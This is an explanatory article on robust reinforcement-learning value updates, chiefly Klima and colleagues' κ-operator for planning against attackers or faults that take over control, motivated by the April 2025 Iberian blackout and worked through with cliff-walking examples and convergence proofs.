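# Robust value-update operators for reinforcement learning in networks where local failures can spread

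## Why local failures matter and what a reinforcement learner does by default

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves its decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and revises its estimates of how much future reward each action brings. The rule for revising those estimates is called the value update. Common versions of this rule assume that the learner will keep choosing the actions. A robust value-update operator instead allows for a broken component or a hijacked controller, and gives a lower value to situations where such an event could do great harm. These operators are of most interest in systems where a small fault can have very large consequences, such as electricity grids.

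### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the findings of the official investigation in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). According to the report, the blackout was the most severe on the European system in over 20 years and had no single root cause.

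The morning had seemed normal, and the operators' calculations showed that the grid was N-1 secure, meaning it could survive the loss of any one component, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Shortly after noon, the power flows oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France responded by cutting cross-border exports and reconnecting lines. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that these measures damped the oscillations but raised voltages.

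At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection switched off a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. According to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kV at that moment, well below the Spanish upper limit of 435 kV. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW of solar power near Badajoz disconnected, followed within two seconds by 928 MW of wind and solar power across five provinces.

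These trips were linked by reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that swings back and forth without delivering energy. Generators that absorb it hold the voltage down. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing it. The voltage then rose for neighbouring plants, and their protection switched them off too. This is called a cascade, in which one component's failure raises the load or the risk on others, which then fail in turn. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected. POWER reports that automatic load shedding worked as designed. But engineers had designed it mainly for shortages of generation, and it could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

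By Digital Substation's figures, Spain and Portugal lost all of their load in the 2025 blackout, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively. The three trips that started the blackout totaled 2,010 MW, about 8% of the Spanish loss. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. Swissinfo's *Una sobretensión y otros factores provocaron el apagón de 2025* reports that the internet, mobile networks, traffic lights and banking also stopped.

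At 12:32, just before the voltage began its final rise, the grid was in a state that a learning algorithm could recognize as bad only from what could follow it. Voltages had settled below 420 kV and customers had power, so the state was good by any measure of current performance. But the Panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive-power margins could have prevented the cascade.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* that a failure of a few nodes, or an attack on them, can have knock-on effects that destabilise a whole network. Besides grids, they name air traffic and transport networks, communication networks and security systems. New technology can add to the risk. For example, a smart grid needs communication channels to manage energy across many sites, and an attacker can target those channels. Klima and colleagues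 focus on what they call significant rare events, which are improbable but harmful enough to change which policy is best. Their remedy, the κ-operator, changes the standard value calculation by averaging the value of the next state over who may be in control there.

### States, actions and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a finite set of states s, for instance which lines and plants of a grid are running and at what voltage;
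- a finite set of actions a, such as switching a line or changing a generator's output;
- a reward R(s, a), the number the learner receives for taking action a in state s, written r when it refers to one observed step;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of taking each action a in each state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated total discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

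Q-values have a recursive structure, which the Bellman equation expresses:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) = Σₐ′ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the states it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values under the policy. A Bellman operator is the procedure of applying the right-hand side to one complete set of value estimates to get the next.

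Applying it directly requires the transition probabilities, which a learner in a real system seldom has. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by using the one next state that the learner actually reached. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression r + γ V(s′) is the update target. The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. If the next state ends the task, its value is zero. Suppose the old estimate is −10, the reward is −1, the value of the next state is −5, and γ = 1. The target is then −6 and the error is 4, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from −10 to −9.6.

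The update depends on V(s′), the number that represents the whole future after the next step. That number depends on which actions we assume the learner will take in s′.

### Three standard update targets

A learner has to try actions that look inferior, because its estimates may be wrong. Under the commonly used ε-greedy policy, the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. The behaviour policy generates the actions, and the target policy is the one whose value the update estimates. These two policies are the same in an on-policy method and different in an off-policy method.

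| Method | Update target | Next action that the target counts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (off-policy) | r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | the best one, whatever the learner then does |
| SARSA (on-policy) | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | the one the learner actually picks, slips included |
| Expected SARSA (on-policy here) | r + γ Σₐ′ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′) | the average over everything the policy might pick |

SARSA is named after the sequence each update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. For the same Q-values, its target equals Expected SARSA's on average, but each target depends on which next action was sampled, so SARSA's estimates are noisier. When ε shrinks to zero, the behaviour policy becomes greedy and all three targets coincide.

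### The cliff-walking task

A small grid world in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), shows how the choice of target affects behaviour. The grid usually has four rows and twelve columns. The learner starts in the bottom-left cell and must reach the bottom-right cell, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move brings a reward of −1. A step into the cliff brings −100 and puts the learner back at the start. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

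The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 moves. A route one row further from the edge takes 15 moves, and one along the top row takes 17. The edge route is best for a learner that never slips. But with ε = 0.1 and four directions to choose from, a learner on the edge accidentally steps down once in forty moves on average. Over ten edge cells, this gives it a roughly 22% chance of falling on each crossing. The 15-move route is then the better choice, because its two extra moves remove nearly all of that risk.

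Q-learning nevertheless settles on the edge. Take an edge cell five moves from the goal, in a table of Q-values that is correct for the shortest route. Moving right has the value −5. Moving up or left has −7, and stepping down has −113 (the fall plus 13 moves from the start). Now let the learner arrive in this cell from the one to its left, and compare the targets for that move:

- Q-learning uses only the −5, and its target is −6.
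- Expected SARSA weights the −5 by 0.925 and each of the other three values by 0.025, and its target is −8.8.
- SARSA's target is −6 on most visits and −114 on one visit in forty, with the same average of −8.8.

Q-learning's table contains the value of −113 throughout, which deters the learner from stepping down in that cell. But the maximum excludes this value, so it never lowers the value of standing there or of any cell that leads there. In the two SARSA methods, the penalty for the fall spreads back to earlier cells a little at each update, until the route along the edge has a lower value than a longer one. Zhong reports this contrast in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, where SARSA keeps its distance from the cliff and takes more steps as a result.

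SARSA does not solve the robustness problem. Bloembergen's slides, *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains*, describe on-policy learners as safer only "in some sense", against mistakes and exploration. Their caution comes from ε, which is meant for gathering information, and it disappears as ε goes to zero. It also suits only uniformly random slips. An attacker who seized control on 10% of steps would step down every time, raising the chance of a fall along the ten edge cells from 22% to about 65%. SARSA's target does not account for this unless such attacks happen during training.

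### Why waiting for disasters teaches so little

A learner that experiences enough attacks and failures will account for them in its value estimates, but when they are rare, learning is slow and the estimates are inaccurate along the way. Suppose an action leads to a reward of −1,000 once in a thousand times and 0 otherwise, so that its correct value is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at zero stays there until the first failure, on average a thousand trials in, and then drops to −100. After about 44 uneventful trials it is back above −1 and drifting towards zero. The estimate is therefore nearly always too optimistic, and far too pessimistic for a short while after each failure. A learning rate that declines over time removes the swings, but the learner still needs many thousands of trials for every state and action where the danger exists.

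In a real network, each of those trials is a disaster. Some disasters also have no precedent. The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, so a learner trained on every earlier European blackout would have seen no example of one. Even after an event has been observed, its cause may remain unclear. Swissinfo reports that the Panel could not determine what had triggered the overvoltage protection in most of the disconnections across the five provinces. A learner that has lost control of the system may also be unable to record or learn anything during the event, which Klima and colleagues give as a reason to build the possibility of losing control into the update beforehand.

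Training in a simulator avoids physical damage, and some methods also generate rare events as often as the learner needs them. Klima and colleagues point out that these methods require control over how often the events occur and a model to sample them from. Their own approach also needs a model, but a much smaller one that specifies who might take over, with what probability, and what they would then do. The learner can still discover how the rest of the environment behaves through ordinary experience.

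### A penalty in the reward and a change in the update

Changing the reward is the most familiar way to make a learner careful. In cliff walking, however, Q-learning still converges to the route along the edge even if the penalty for falling is raised from 100 to a million, because its update uses the maximum action value in each state and ignores the low value of stepping off. The penalty has to go on the edge cells themselves, so that the learner incurs it even when it doesn't fall.

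The next row up takes two extra moves and the edge route crosses ten exposed cells, so any penalty above 0.2 per exposed cell moves Q-learning one row away from the edge. With a cliff only four cells wide, the threshold would be 0.5. These thresholds depend on the geometry of the detour, not on how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do, and a designer would have to recalculate them for every layout. In a power grid with thousands of lines, the danger of a state depends on which other states it can lead to, so choosing such penalties by hand means doing the value calculation that the learner was supposed to do.

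A changed update alters V(s′) and leaves the reward alone. The designer specifies a failure, for instance that with some small probability per step an attacker picks the next action, and the update uses the learner's own Q-values to compute how much that failure would reduce the value of each state. The reduction is large on the edge of the cliff, where one action has the value −113, and close to zero in the top row, where a wrong move wastes a step or two. It changes as the estimates improve, and it passes back to earlier states through the same recursion as every other value. Because the reward still measures what the system's operator cares about, one can compare a cautious policy and a bold one on the same scale and see how much reward the cautious one gives up.

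The two approaches are mathematically close, since one can always rewrite a reduction in the next state's value as a penalty that varies from state to state. They differ in where the numbers come from. Klima and colleagues distinguish the transition probabilities, which belong to the environment, from the expected probability of a significant rare event, which belongs to the learner's internal model. They mention the alternative of adding a marker to the state that records who is in control, but this would double the number of states and make the loss of control another event for the learner to experience. Keeping the loss of control in the update makes the degree of caution an explicit parameter that a person has to choose. The resulting policy depends on how well that choice and the assumed failure match what the network will face.

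## How the κ-operator changes the value update

The standard update targets differ only in how they reduce the next state's Q-values to a single number, V(s′). The κ-operator also changes V(s′), by averaging over every controller that might choose the next action.

### The general form

Klima and colleagues begin with a list of controllers, σ₁ to σₘ. Each is a policy in the usual sense, so σᵢ(s, a) is the probability that controller i takes action a in state s. One entry in the list is the learner's own policy π. The others are alternate controllers: an attacker, a fault, or any other process that picks the action when the learner does not. Exactly one controller acts at each step, and p(σᵢ | s) is the probability that controller i is the one acting in state s. The value of a state is then:

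V(s) = Σᵢ p(σᵢ | s) Σₐ σᵢ(s, a) Q(s, a)

The inner sum is the average Q-value of the actions that controller i would take. The outer sum averages these averages over the controllers, weighting each controller by its chance of being in control. The learner uses the result as V(s′) in the ordinary temporal-difference update, which is otherwise unchanged.

In the cell on the edge of the cliff, five moves from the goal, the four actions have the values −5, −7, −7 and −113. In this example, the learner is in control 93% of the time, a fault that picks actions at random 5% of the time, and an attacker 2% of the time. The learner would take the best action, worth −5. The random fault would get the average of the four values, −33, and the attacker would step off the cliff, for −113. Under the κ-operator, the value of the cell is 0.93 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−33) + 0.02 × (−113) = −8.56, whereas Q-learning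 would use −5.

All three controllers share one table of Q-values because Q(s, a) is the value of action a once the system has carried it out, regardless of who chose it. In a power grid, for example, opening a line has the same physical effect whether an operator or an intruder sends the command. For the same reason, the chance of an attack affects Q(s, a) only through the next state. The chance that a different action is carried out in s lowers the value of s, which in turn lowers the Q-values of the actions that lead to s.

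Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, in *Learning robust policies when losing control* (2018), call the mixture of all controllers the composite policy. This is the policy that the whole system executes, including malfunctions and attacks, and V(s) is the ordinary expected value of following it. They contrast this with robust control theory, which looks for one policy that stabilises every system in a set of possible systems. Once each controller has a probability, there is only one system to plan for, and the aim is to do well on average. The word "robust" can mislead here, because a high V(s) predicts a high average reward at an assumed failure rate but does not limit the loss in the worst run.

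### Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ)

The simplest case has two controllers, the learner and an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible. The attacker takes over with the same probability κ in every state, so the learner keeps control with probability 1 − κ. If the learner's target policy is greedy, it puts all its weight on the action with the highest Q-value, and its inner sum is just the maximum. The attacker puts all its weight on the action with the lowest Q-value. The general form becomes:

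V(s) = (1 − κ) maxₐ Q(s, a) + κ minₐ Q(s, a)

Q-learning with this value for the next state is Q(κ). Expected SARSA(κ) keeps the same attacker and replaces the maximum by the average over what the learner's own policy would do, exploratory slips included:

V(s) = (1 − κ) Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a) + κ minₐ Q(s, a)

Here is one full Q(κ) update on the cliff, with κ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The learner is six moves from the goal, and its estimate for moving right is −6, the correct value for the shortest route without attacks.

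1. The learner moves right, receives the reward of −1 and arrives in the edge cell five moves from the goal.
2. It looks up the Q-values there: −5, −7, −7 and −113.
3. It multiplies the largest by 0.9, which gives −4.5, and the smallest by 0.1, which gives −11.3.
4. It adds the two. The value of the cell is −15.8.
5. It adds the reward. The update target is −16.8, where Q-learning's was −6.
6. The temporal-difference error is −16.8 − (−6) = −10.8. The learner adds a tenth of it to the old estimate, which moves from −6 to −7.08.

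Expected SARSA(κ) differs only in the third step, where it uses the average over the learner's own policy. With ε = 0.1, that average is −7.8, so the cell's value is 0.9 × (−7.8) − 11.3 = −18.32 and the target is −19.32.

In both cases, the learner moved right as it intended and no attack took place. The attacker entered the update only as a weight of 0.1 on a value already in the table. This removes the swings in value estimates that occur when a learner has to wait for disasters to happen. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand loss, once the table holds −1,000 for the worst action and 0 for the other, κ = 0.001 gives V(s) = −1 at every update.

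Expected SARSA(κ) is more cautious than Q(κ) because it accounts for unwanted actions by both the attacker and the learner itself. It suits a system that will keep exploring after deployment. As exploration fades out, the two methods' targets become the same, as they do for standard Q-learning and Expected SARSA. As κ goes to zero, the methods reduce to those standard versions. Klima and colleagues proved that both κ-methods converge under stated conditions.

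### Choosing between two states

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions that bring the same reward, one leading to state N and the other to state W. In N, the intended action is worth −10 and the worst action −100. In W, the intended action is worth −12 and the worst −15. Under Q(κ), with no discounting, the two states have the values:

V(N) = (1 − κ)(−10) + κ(−100) = −10 − 90κ

V(W) = (1 − κ)(−12) + κ(−15) = −12 − 3κ

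The two are equal when 87κ = 2, so the learner prefers W once κ exceeds 2/87, or about 0.023.

| κ | V(N) | V(W) | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −12 | N |
| 0.01 | −10.9 | −12.03 | N |
| 0.05 | −14.5 | −12.15 | W |
| 0.1 | −19 | −12.3 | W |

Rewriting the formula as V(s) = max Q − κ (max Q − min Q) shows that a state loses κ times the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. This gap is 90 in N and 3 in W. The learner had to estimate these action values anyway, and the calculation has no separate penalty term.

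The degree of caution also depends on the learner. Suppose N and W have only these two actions and an Expected SARSA(κ) learner explores with ε = 0.01. Even without an attacker, exploration lowers the value of N to −10.45 and that of W to −12.015, and the learner switches to W at κ = 0.018. With ε = 0.1, it prefers W even at κ = 0. A designer who wants κ alone to set the degree of caution should therefore use Q(κ) or gradually reduce exploration to zero.

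In the cliff task, the same calculation replaces the hand-set penalties that depended on the geometry of the detour. Averaged over the ten edge cells, a fall lowers the return by about 106 compared with carrying on. At κ = 0.003, each cell therefore takes about 0.3 off the value of the edge route, or about 3.2 in total. This exceeds the penalty for the two extra moves on the next route up, so the learner leaves the edge. If the cliff is only four cells wide, the same κ lowers the edge route's value by about 1.2, and the learner rightly stays on it.

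The operator does not lower the value of a state in which every action is worth −100, because there is no gap between the best and worst actions and an attacker can't make matters worse. The state's value is already low, and the Q-values of actions leading to it reflect that. The example of N and W is simplified because it holds the four action values fixed. During learning, they also depend on κ, since each includes the risk of losing control again later.

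### Random faults

A broken component has no aim, and nothing steers it towards the worst action. Klima and colleagues represent such failures by a controller that picks every action with equal probability. The average over all actions then takes the place of the minimum:

V(s) = (1 − κ) maxₐ Q(s, a) + κ (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

|A| is the number of actions. In the edge cell, with κ = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−33) = −7.8, compared with −15.8 for the attacker.

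Expected SARSA with ε = 0.1 also gives exactly −7.8. In the value calculation, ε-greedy exploration is equivalent to a random fault with κ = ε. Klima and colleagues note that an earlier convergence proof for learners that never stop exploring can therefore be read as a model of random failures. The two methods still differ in practice because κ stays in the target at the value the designer chose, however little the learner explores.

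Random faults call for less caution than attacks, and the difference grows with the number of actions. If states N and W have two actions each, a random fault picks the bad one half the time, and the learner switches to W at κ = 0.046, compared with 0.023 for an attack. With ten actions in each state, nine of them as good as the intended one, the learner switches only at κ = 0.23. A grid operator has thousands of possible switching actions, most of them harmless, so whether we assume random faults or attacks could matter more than misjudging how often they happen by a factor of several.

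Real faults are seldom uniformly random either. A circuit breaker may stick in one position, or a controller may lose power and do nothing. The general form can represent both as controllers that always take the same action, but the designer has to anticipate these faults.

### What the designer supplies and what the learner finds out

The designer supplies the list of controllers and their probabilities, at least approximately, and the learner learns the rest from experience. The method is therefore model-based with respect to failures and model-free with respect to the environment. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), in *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, treat the failure model as a target that the designer sets. They argue that this is useful in many real domains because experts there know what kinds of attack or malfunction to expect.

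Knowing the kind of attack is easier than estimating κ, the probability of a takeover at each step. Even a κ of 0.1 means a 75% chance of at least one takeover on a 13-move walk past the cliff. A power grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so one expected takeover a year corresponds to a κ of about 0.00001. At that level, a state loses one unit of value only if its worst action is about 100,000 units worse than its best. The designer therefore needs a realistic penalty for a blackout, because capping it at a convenient figure will produce a policy that ignores the risk. Klima and colleagues tested somewhat inaccurate values of κ, but in grid worlds where attacks were far more frequent than this.

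No attack need occur in training, but the minimum can only pick out a disastrous action if the learner has an estimate of how disastrous it is. In the cliff example, the value of −113 enters the table because the learner steps off the edge while exploring. Until then, the edge cell appears as safe as any other, whatever κ is. One fall isn't enough to learn this value, since a learning rate of 0.1 moves an estimate that began at zero only a tenth of the way there. The abstract of Klima and colleagues' first workshop paper accurately describes this as learning safe strategies "from mistakes, possibly even before attacks occur".

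For a real network, the mistakes would have to happen in a simulator, or someone would have to enter the values of the worst actions by hand. The advantage over the standard methods is that the mistakes don't have to match the attacks in rate or pattern. A few exploratory falls in each place are enough to learn how bad a fall is there, and κ then sets how much weight the update gives it.

The formulas above also assume that who acts is drawn independently at every step, so with κ = 0.01 the probability of five hostile actions in a row is one in ten billion. An intruder who breaks into a control room would probably keep control for longer than one step. The first workshop paper defines a control transition function, in which the chance of being in control next can depend on who is in control now, but its value formula and those in the later versions use only the overall probability of each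 controller. In the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues list attacks that last several steps among future extensions.

### From minimax-Q to β-pessimistic Q-learning

The idea of putting a minimum into the Q-learning update came from the study of games. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), looked at two players with exactly opposed goals who act at the same time. His minimax-Q algorithm keeps a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of the learner's action a and the opponent's action o. The value of a state is what the learner can secure against the worst reply:

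V(s) = max_π minₒ Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a, o)

The maximum is over action probabilities because a predictable player can be exploited. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. Finding the best probabilities requires solving a small linear program at every update. If the players take turns, the linear program is unnecessary and the formula shortens to maxₐ minₒ Q(s, a, o).

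Littman tried the algorithm on a simple football game played on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, for a million steps each. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their completed games against these challengers. The Q-learning policies won none, even though one of them had won 76% of its games against a hand-written opponent.

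Minimax-Q takes the minimum over an opponent's actions, but it assumes the opponent acts at every step, which is far too pessimistic for rare attacks. The opponent also has its own set of actions, which the learner must observe to fill in the table. The κ-operator's attacker instead chooses from the learner's own actions, so the learner can find a policy's weak points without ever facing an opponent. However, the model covers only attacks that resemble something the learner could have done itself. It excludes, for example, an attacker cutting a cable that the learner has no means of cutting.

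Matthias Heger proposed a different kind of pessimism, also in 1994. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes it. Heger's update keeps the lower of the old estimate and the new target, so an estimate can never rise. It ends up as a lower bound on the reward that an action can bring. This looks sensible in his own example, where one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but may bring only 44 + 2γ, while another always brings 310 + 2γ. Heger's criterion selects the second, which lowers the expected return by 1 but avoids a possible return 266 lower.

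The trouble is that the criterion would make the same choice if the bad outcome happened once in a million years. Chris Gaskett tested Heger's rule in 2003 on a cliff world with random disturbances, and according to García and Fernández he found a pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good. His answer was β-pessimistic Q-learning, which uses this update target:

r + γ [(1 − β) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

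This is the target of Q(κ) if β is replaced by κ. The weight β runs from 0, which gives ordinary Q-learning, to 1, where only the worst next action counts. García and Fernández present this weighting as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. *SQT* (2024), a paper on a related learning method, gives the interpretation relevant here, that the best action follows with probability 1 − β and the worst with probability β. It also equates β = 1 with Heger's method, which is slightly imprecise because Heger's learner still picks its own best action and is pessimistic only about how the environment responds.

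Reading β as a probability helps explain one of Gaskett's results. At β = 0.5, his learner was about as pessimistic as Heger's, though it reached the goal in some cases. At this setting, the learner plans as if an adversary will take control at every second step on average, so hardly any route past a cliff is worth attempting.

*Balanced Q-learning* (Karimpanal, Le and colleagues, 2021) later used the same mixture of maximum and minimum to reduce estimation errors. When Q-values are noisy, the largest of several estimates tends to be too high and the smallest too low, so mixing them partly offsets the errors. The algorithm starts with all the weight on the maximum and adjusts it during learning, using the latest temporal-difference error. The weight is adjusted to speed up learning and doesn't estimate the chance of any event, so a designer who let κ change in this way would no longer know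 what rate of attack the policy was prepared for. The paper's analysis of noise does apply to Q(κ), though. While estimates are still poor, the minimum will usually exaggerate how bad an attack would be, and the maximum how well things go without one.

### What the papers of 2018 and 2019 added

Klima, Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls built on a formula that Gaskett had already published. In their first workshop paper, they replaced the general trade-off between optimism and pessimism with an explicit model of who is in control, where the alternate controller could be an attacker, a random fault or someone with different goals. They introduced Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ), at first for two cooperating agents, with an attacker able to take control of one at a time.

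The second workshop paper separated two cases that the first had introduced together. In the basic model, all controllers can be described in terms of the learner's own Q-values, while in the general model each controller has its own value function. Klima and colleagues also added a version for agents that cannot communicate. Each keeps its own Q-values, predicts its partner's next action from past behaviour, and accounts only for attacks on itself.

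In 2019 Klima and colleagues turned the method into an operator that allows any number of controllers and probabilities that may differ from state to state. A designer can then mark a substation with an exposed communication link as more likely to fall to an attacker than the rest of the grid. The paper also contains the single-agent formulas and the convergence proofs. In it, they describe Q(κ) as comparable to Gaskett's method and as one example of the more general operator.

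### A separate value function for each controller

The learner can easily predict an attacker who wants to do maximum harm, because that attacker should choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the learner's own table. Klima and colleagues compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. But an intruder who wants to profit from electricity prices would open whichever switches pay him best, and the grid operator can't tell from its Q-values which those are.

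For such cases both workshop papers of 2018 propose a separate Q-function Qᵢ for each controller. The value of the next state is the weighted sum V(s′) = Σᵢ p(σᵢ) Vᵢ(s′), where Vᵢ comes from controller i's own table. All the tables learn from the same stream of experience, which the learner's behaviour policy π generates:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [σᵢ(s, a) / π(s, a)] [r + γ V(s′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The ratio σᵢ(s, a) / π(s, a) is an importance-sampling weight that corrects for the difference in how often controller i and the learner take each action. If the learner takes an action one time in forty and the intruder would take it every time, the weight is 40. If the intruder would never take it, the weight is zero and the intruder's table stays unchanged. Large weights make learning unstable. With α = 0.1, a weight of 40 moves the estimate by four times the error, far past the target. The papers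 mention Retrace(λ), which caps such weights, as an alternative.

The proposal has a deeper problem than unstable weights. In the papers' update, every table uses the same reward r and the same V(s′). Once learning has settled, an action that both the learner and the intruder might take therefore has the same value in both tables, and the second table adds nothing. The tables can differ only if the intruder's contains his own reward, but then the weighted sum adds his gains to the learner's losses. Suppose κ = 0.1, the learner's intended action in N is worth −10, and the intruder would take an action that is worth 50 to him and −30 to the learner. The correct value of N is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−30) = −12. The weighted sum of the two tables gives 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 50 = −4, and the learner would seek out the states where the intruder profits most.

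This problem does not appear in either paper's experiments, because both use the basic model with a single table. The general form of 2019 also avoids it, because it uses the alternate controller's policy to predict the action and the learner's own Q-value to evaluate it. A second table could still be useful for predicting what an intruder with his own aims will do, as long as its values are not included in the average. Klima and colleagues leave that prediction to future work and suggest using opponent-modelling methods to learn the adversary's objective from experience.

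## What has been proved about the κ-operator

Klima and colleagues proved in 2019 that repeated updates with the κ-operator converge to the same Q-values whatever the initial guesses, if the learner keeps a finite table of Q-values and meets a few conditions. A proof was needed because each update starts from Q-values that are still partly wrong, and those same values determine what the imagined attacker does. Most of the proof is a short argument about distances between tables.

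### Why the estimates settle on one answer

Take two tables of Q-values, Q and Q′, for the same task, and let d be the largest difference between them in any entry. An operation that never increases this largest difference is a non-expansion. An operation that shrinks it by a fixed factor below one is a contraction. The κ-operator is a contraction, for the following reasons:

1. The maximum is a non-expansion. Let a be the best action in some state according to Q. In Q′ the same action is worth at most d less, and the maximum in Q′ is at least as high as that. The maximum therefore falls by at most d from Q to Q′. Swapping the tables shows that it rises by at most d.
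2. The minimum is a non-expansion too, by the same argument applied to the worst action.
3. So is their weighted average. If both the maximum and the minimum differ by at most d, then (1 − κ) max Q + κ min Q differs by at most (1 − κ)d + κd = d.
4. Averaging over the possible next states changes nothing, because their probabilities also add up to one.
5. The reward is the same for both tables and cancels. The discount factor multiplies what is left, so the new tables differ by at most γd.

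In the cell on the edge of the cliff, the Q-values were −5, −7, −7 and −113. Suppose a second table has −8, −6, −7 and −110 there, so that d = 3. With κ = 0.1, the cell is worth −15.8 in the first table and −16.4 in the second. These values differ by 0.6, well within the limit.

When the operator is applied repeatedly to a table, each change is at most γ times the size of the previous one, so the changes add up to a finite total and the table approaches a limit. There is only one limit, because if the operator left two tables unchanged, the distance between them would be at most γ times itself and therefore zero. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 applications, and with γ = 0.99 within 459. This guarantee does not depend on κ, so the guaranteed number of sweeps through the table is the same whether or not one plans for an attacker.

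The limit is the robust Q-function, written Q\*κ, and it solves this equation:

Q\*κ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [(1 − κ) maxₐ′ Q\*κ(s′, a′) + κ minₐ′ Q\*κ(s′, a′)]

The same reasoning limits the error caused by misjudging κ. Let D be the largest gap in value between the best and the worst action in any state. If the designer's κ is off by Δ, no entry in the final table is off by more than γΔD / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, D = 100 and an error of 0.001 in κ, this bound is 9.9. The values therefore change continuously with κ. The best policy can still switch abruptly, as it did between states N and W, but near the switching point the two policies have almost the same value.

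### Generalized Markov decision processes

That argument covers updates of the whole table, whereas a temporal-difference learner changes one entry at a time, using a single observed next state. To show that the result is the same in the long run, Klima and colleagues relied on *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, in which Szepesvári and Littman (1996) noted that many decision problems differ from the ordinary one only in how they summarise the possible next states and the available actions.

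| Problem | Summary of next states | Summary of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Markov decision process | average | maximum |
| Heger's worst-case rule | worst possible one | maximum |
| Game with alternating turns | average | maximum on the learner's turn, minimum on the opponent's |
| Learner that never stops exploring | average | average under the ε-greedy policy |
| Q(κ) | average | (1 − κ) maximum + κ minimum |

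If both summaries are non-expansions and γ is below one, the argument above still applies, and the problem has exactly one solution. The same proof therefore covers every row of the table. For a new operator, it is enough to check that its two summaries are non-expansions.

The framework also covers learning from samples. As Klima and colleagues restate the result, a generalized form of Q-learning converges to the solution with probability one under four conditions:

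- the environment draws the next state according to its transition probabilities for the action taken;
- the learning rates for each state and action lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite;
- the summary of actions is a non-expansion;
- rewards are bounded.

To meet the first condition when attacks occur during training, the learner must credit the outcome to the action the system carried out, not the one the learner intended. Otherwise the attacks count twice, once in the observed outcomes and once in κ. With attacks on 10% of steps and κ = 0.1, the worst action would get a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.1.

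The learning rates must have an infinite sum, so that an estimate can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting point, and a finite sum of squares, so that random sampling errors die out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions, whereas a constant rate of 0.1 meets only the first. The sum can be infinite only for an action that the learner tries infinitely often, so the first condition also requires continued exploration. In the cliff example, this includes stepping off every edge cell infinitely often.

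### The convergence theorems of 2019

Klima and colleagues show that, for a fixed κ, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) converge to the robust Q-function. The proof for Q(κ) combines the third step above with the result of Szepesvári and Littman. For Expected SARSA(κ), the exploration rate ε must also stay fixed. Its summary of actions is then a weighted average of the maximum, the plain average over all actions, and the minimum, with weights (1 − κ)(1 − ε), (1 − κ)ε and κ.

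The paper uses the same symbol for both limits, but they are different tables unless ε is zero. The Expected SARSA(κ) table still accounts for exploratory actions, so its values are too pessimistic if exploration stops at deployment.

The other theorem shows that if κ shrinks to zero during training, both methods converge to the Q-values of the ordinary problem without attacks. It requires finite sets of states and actions, the same learning rates, and bounded rewards. Expected SARSA(κ) must also be "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", which means that it never stops trying any action but chooses those with lower estimated values ever more rarely.

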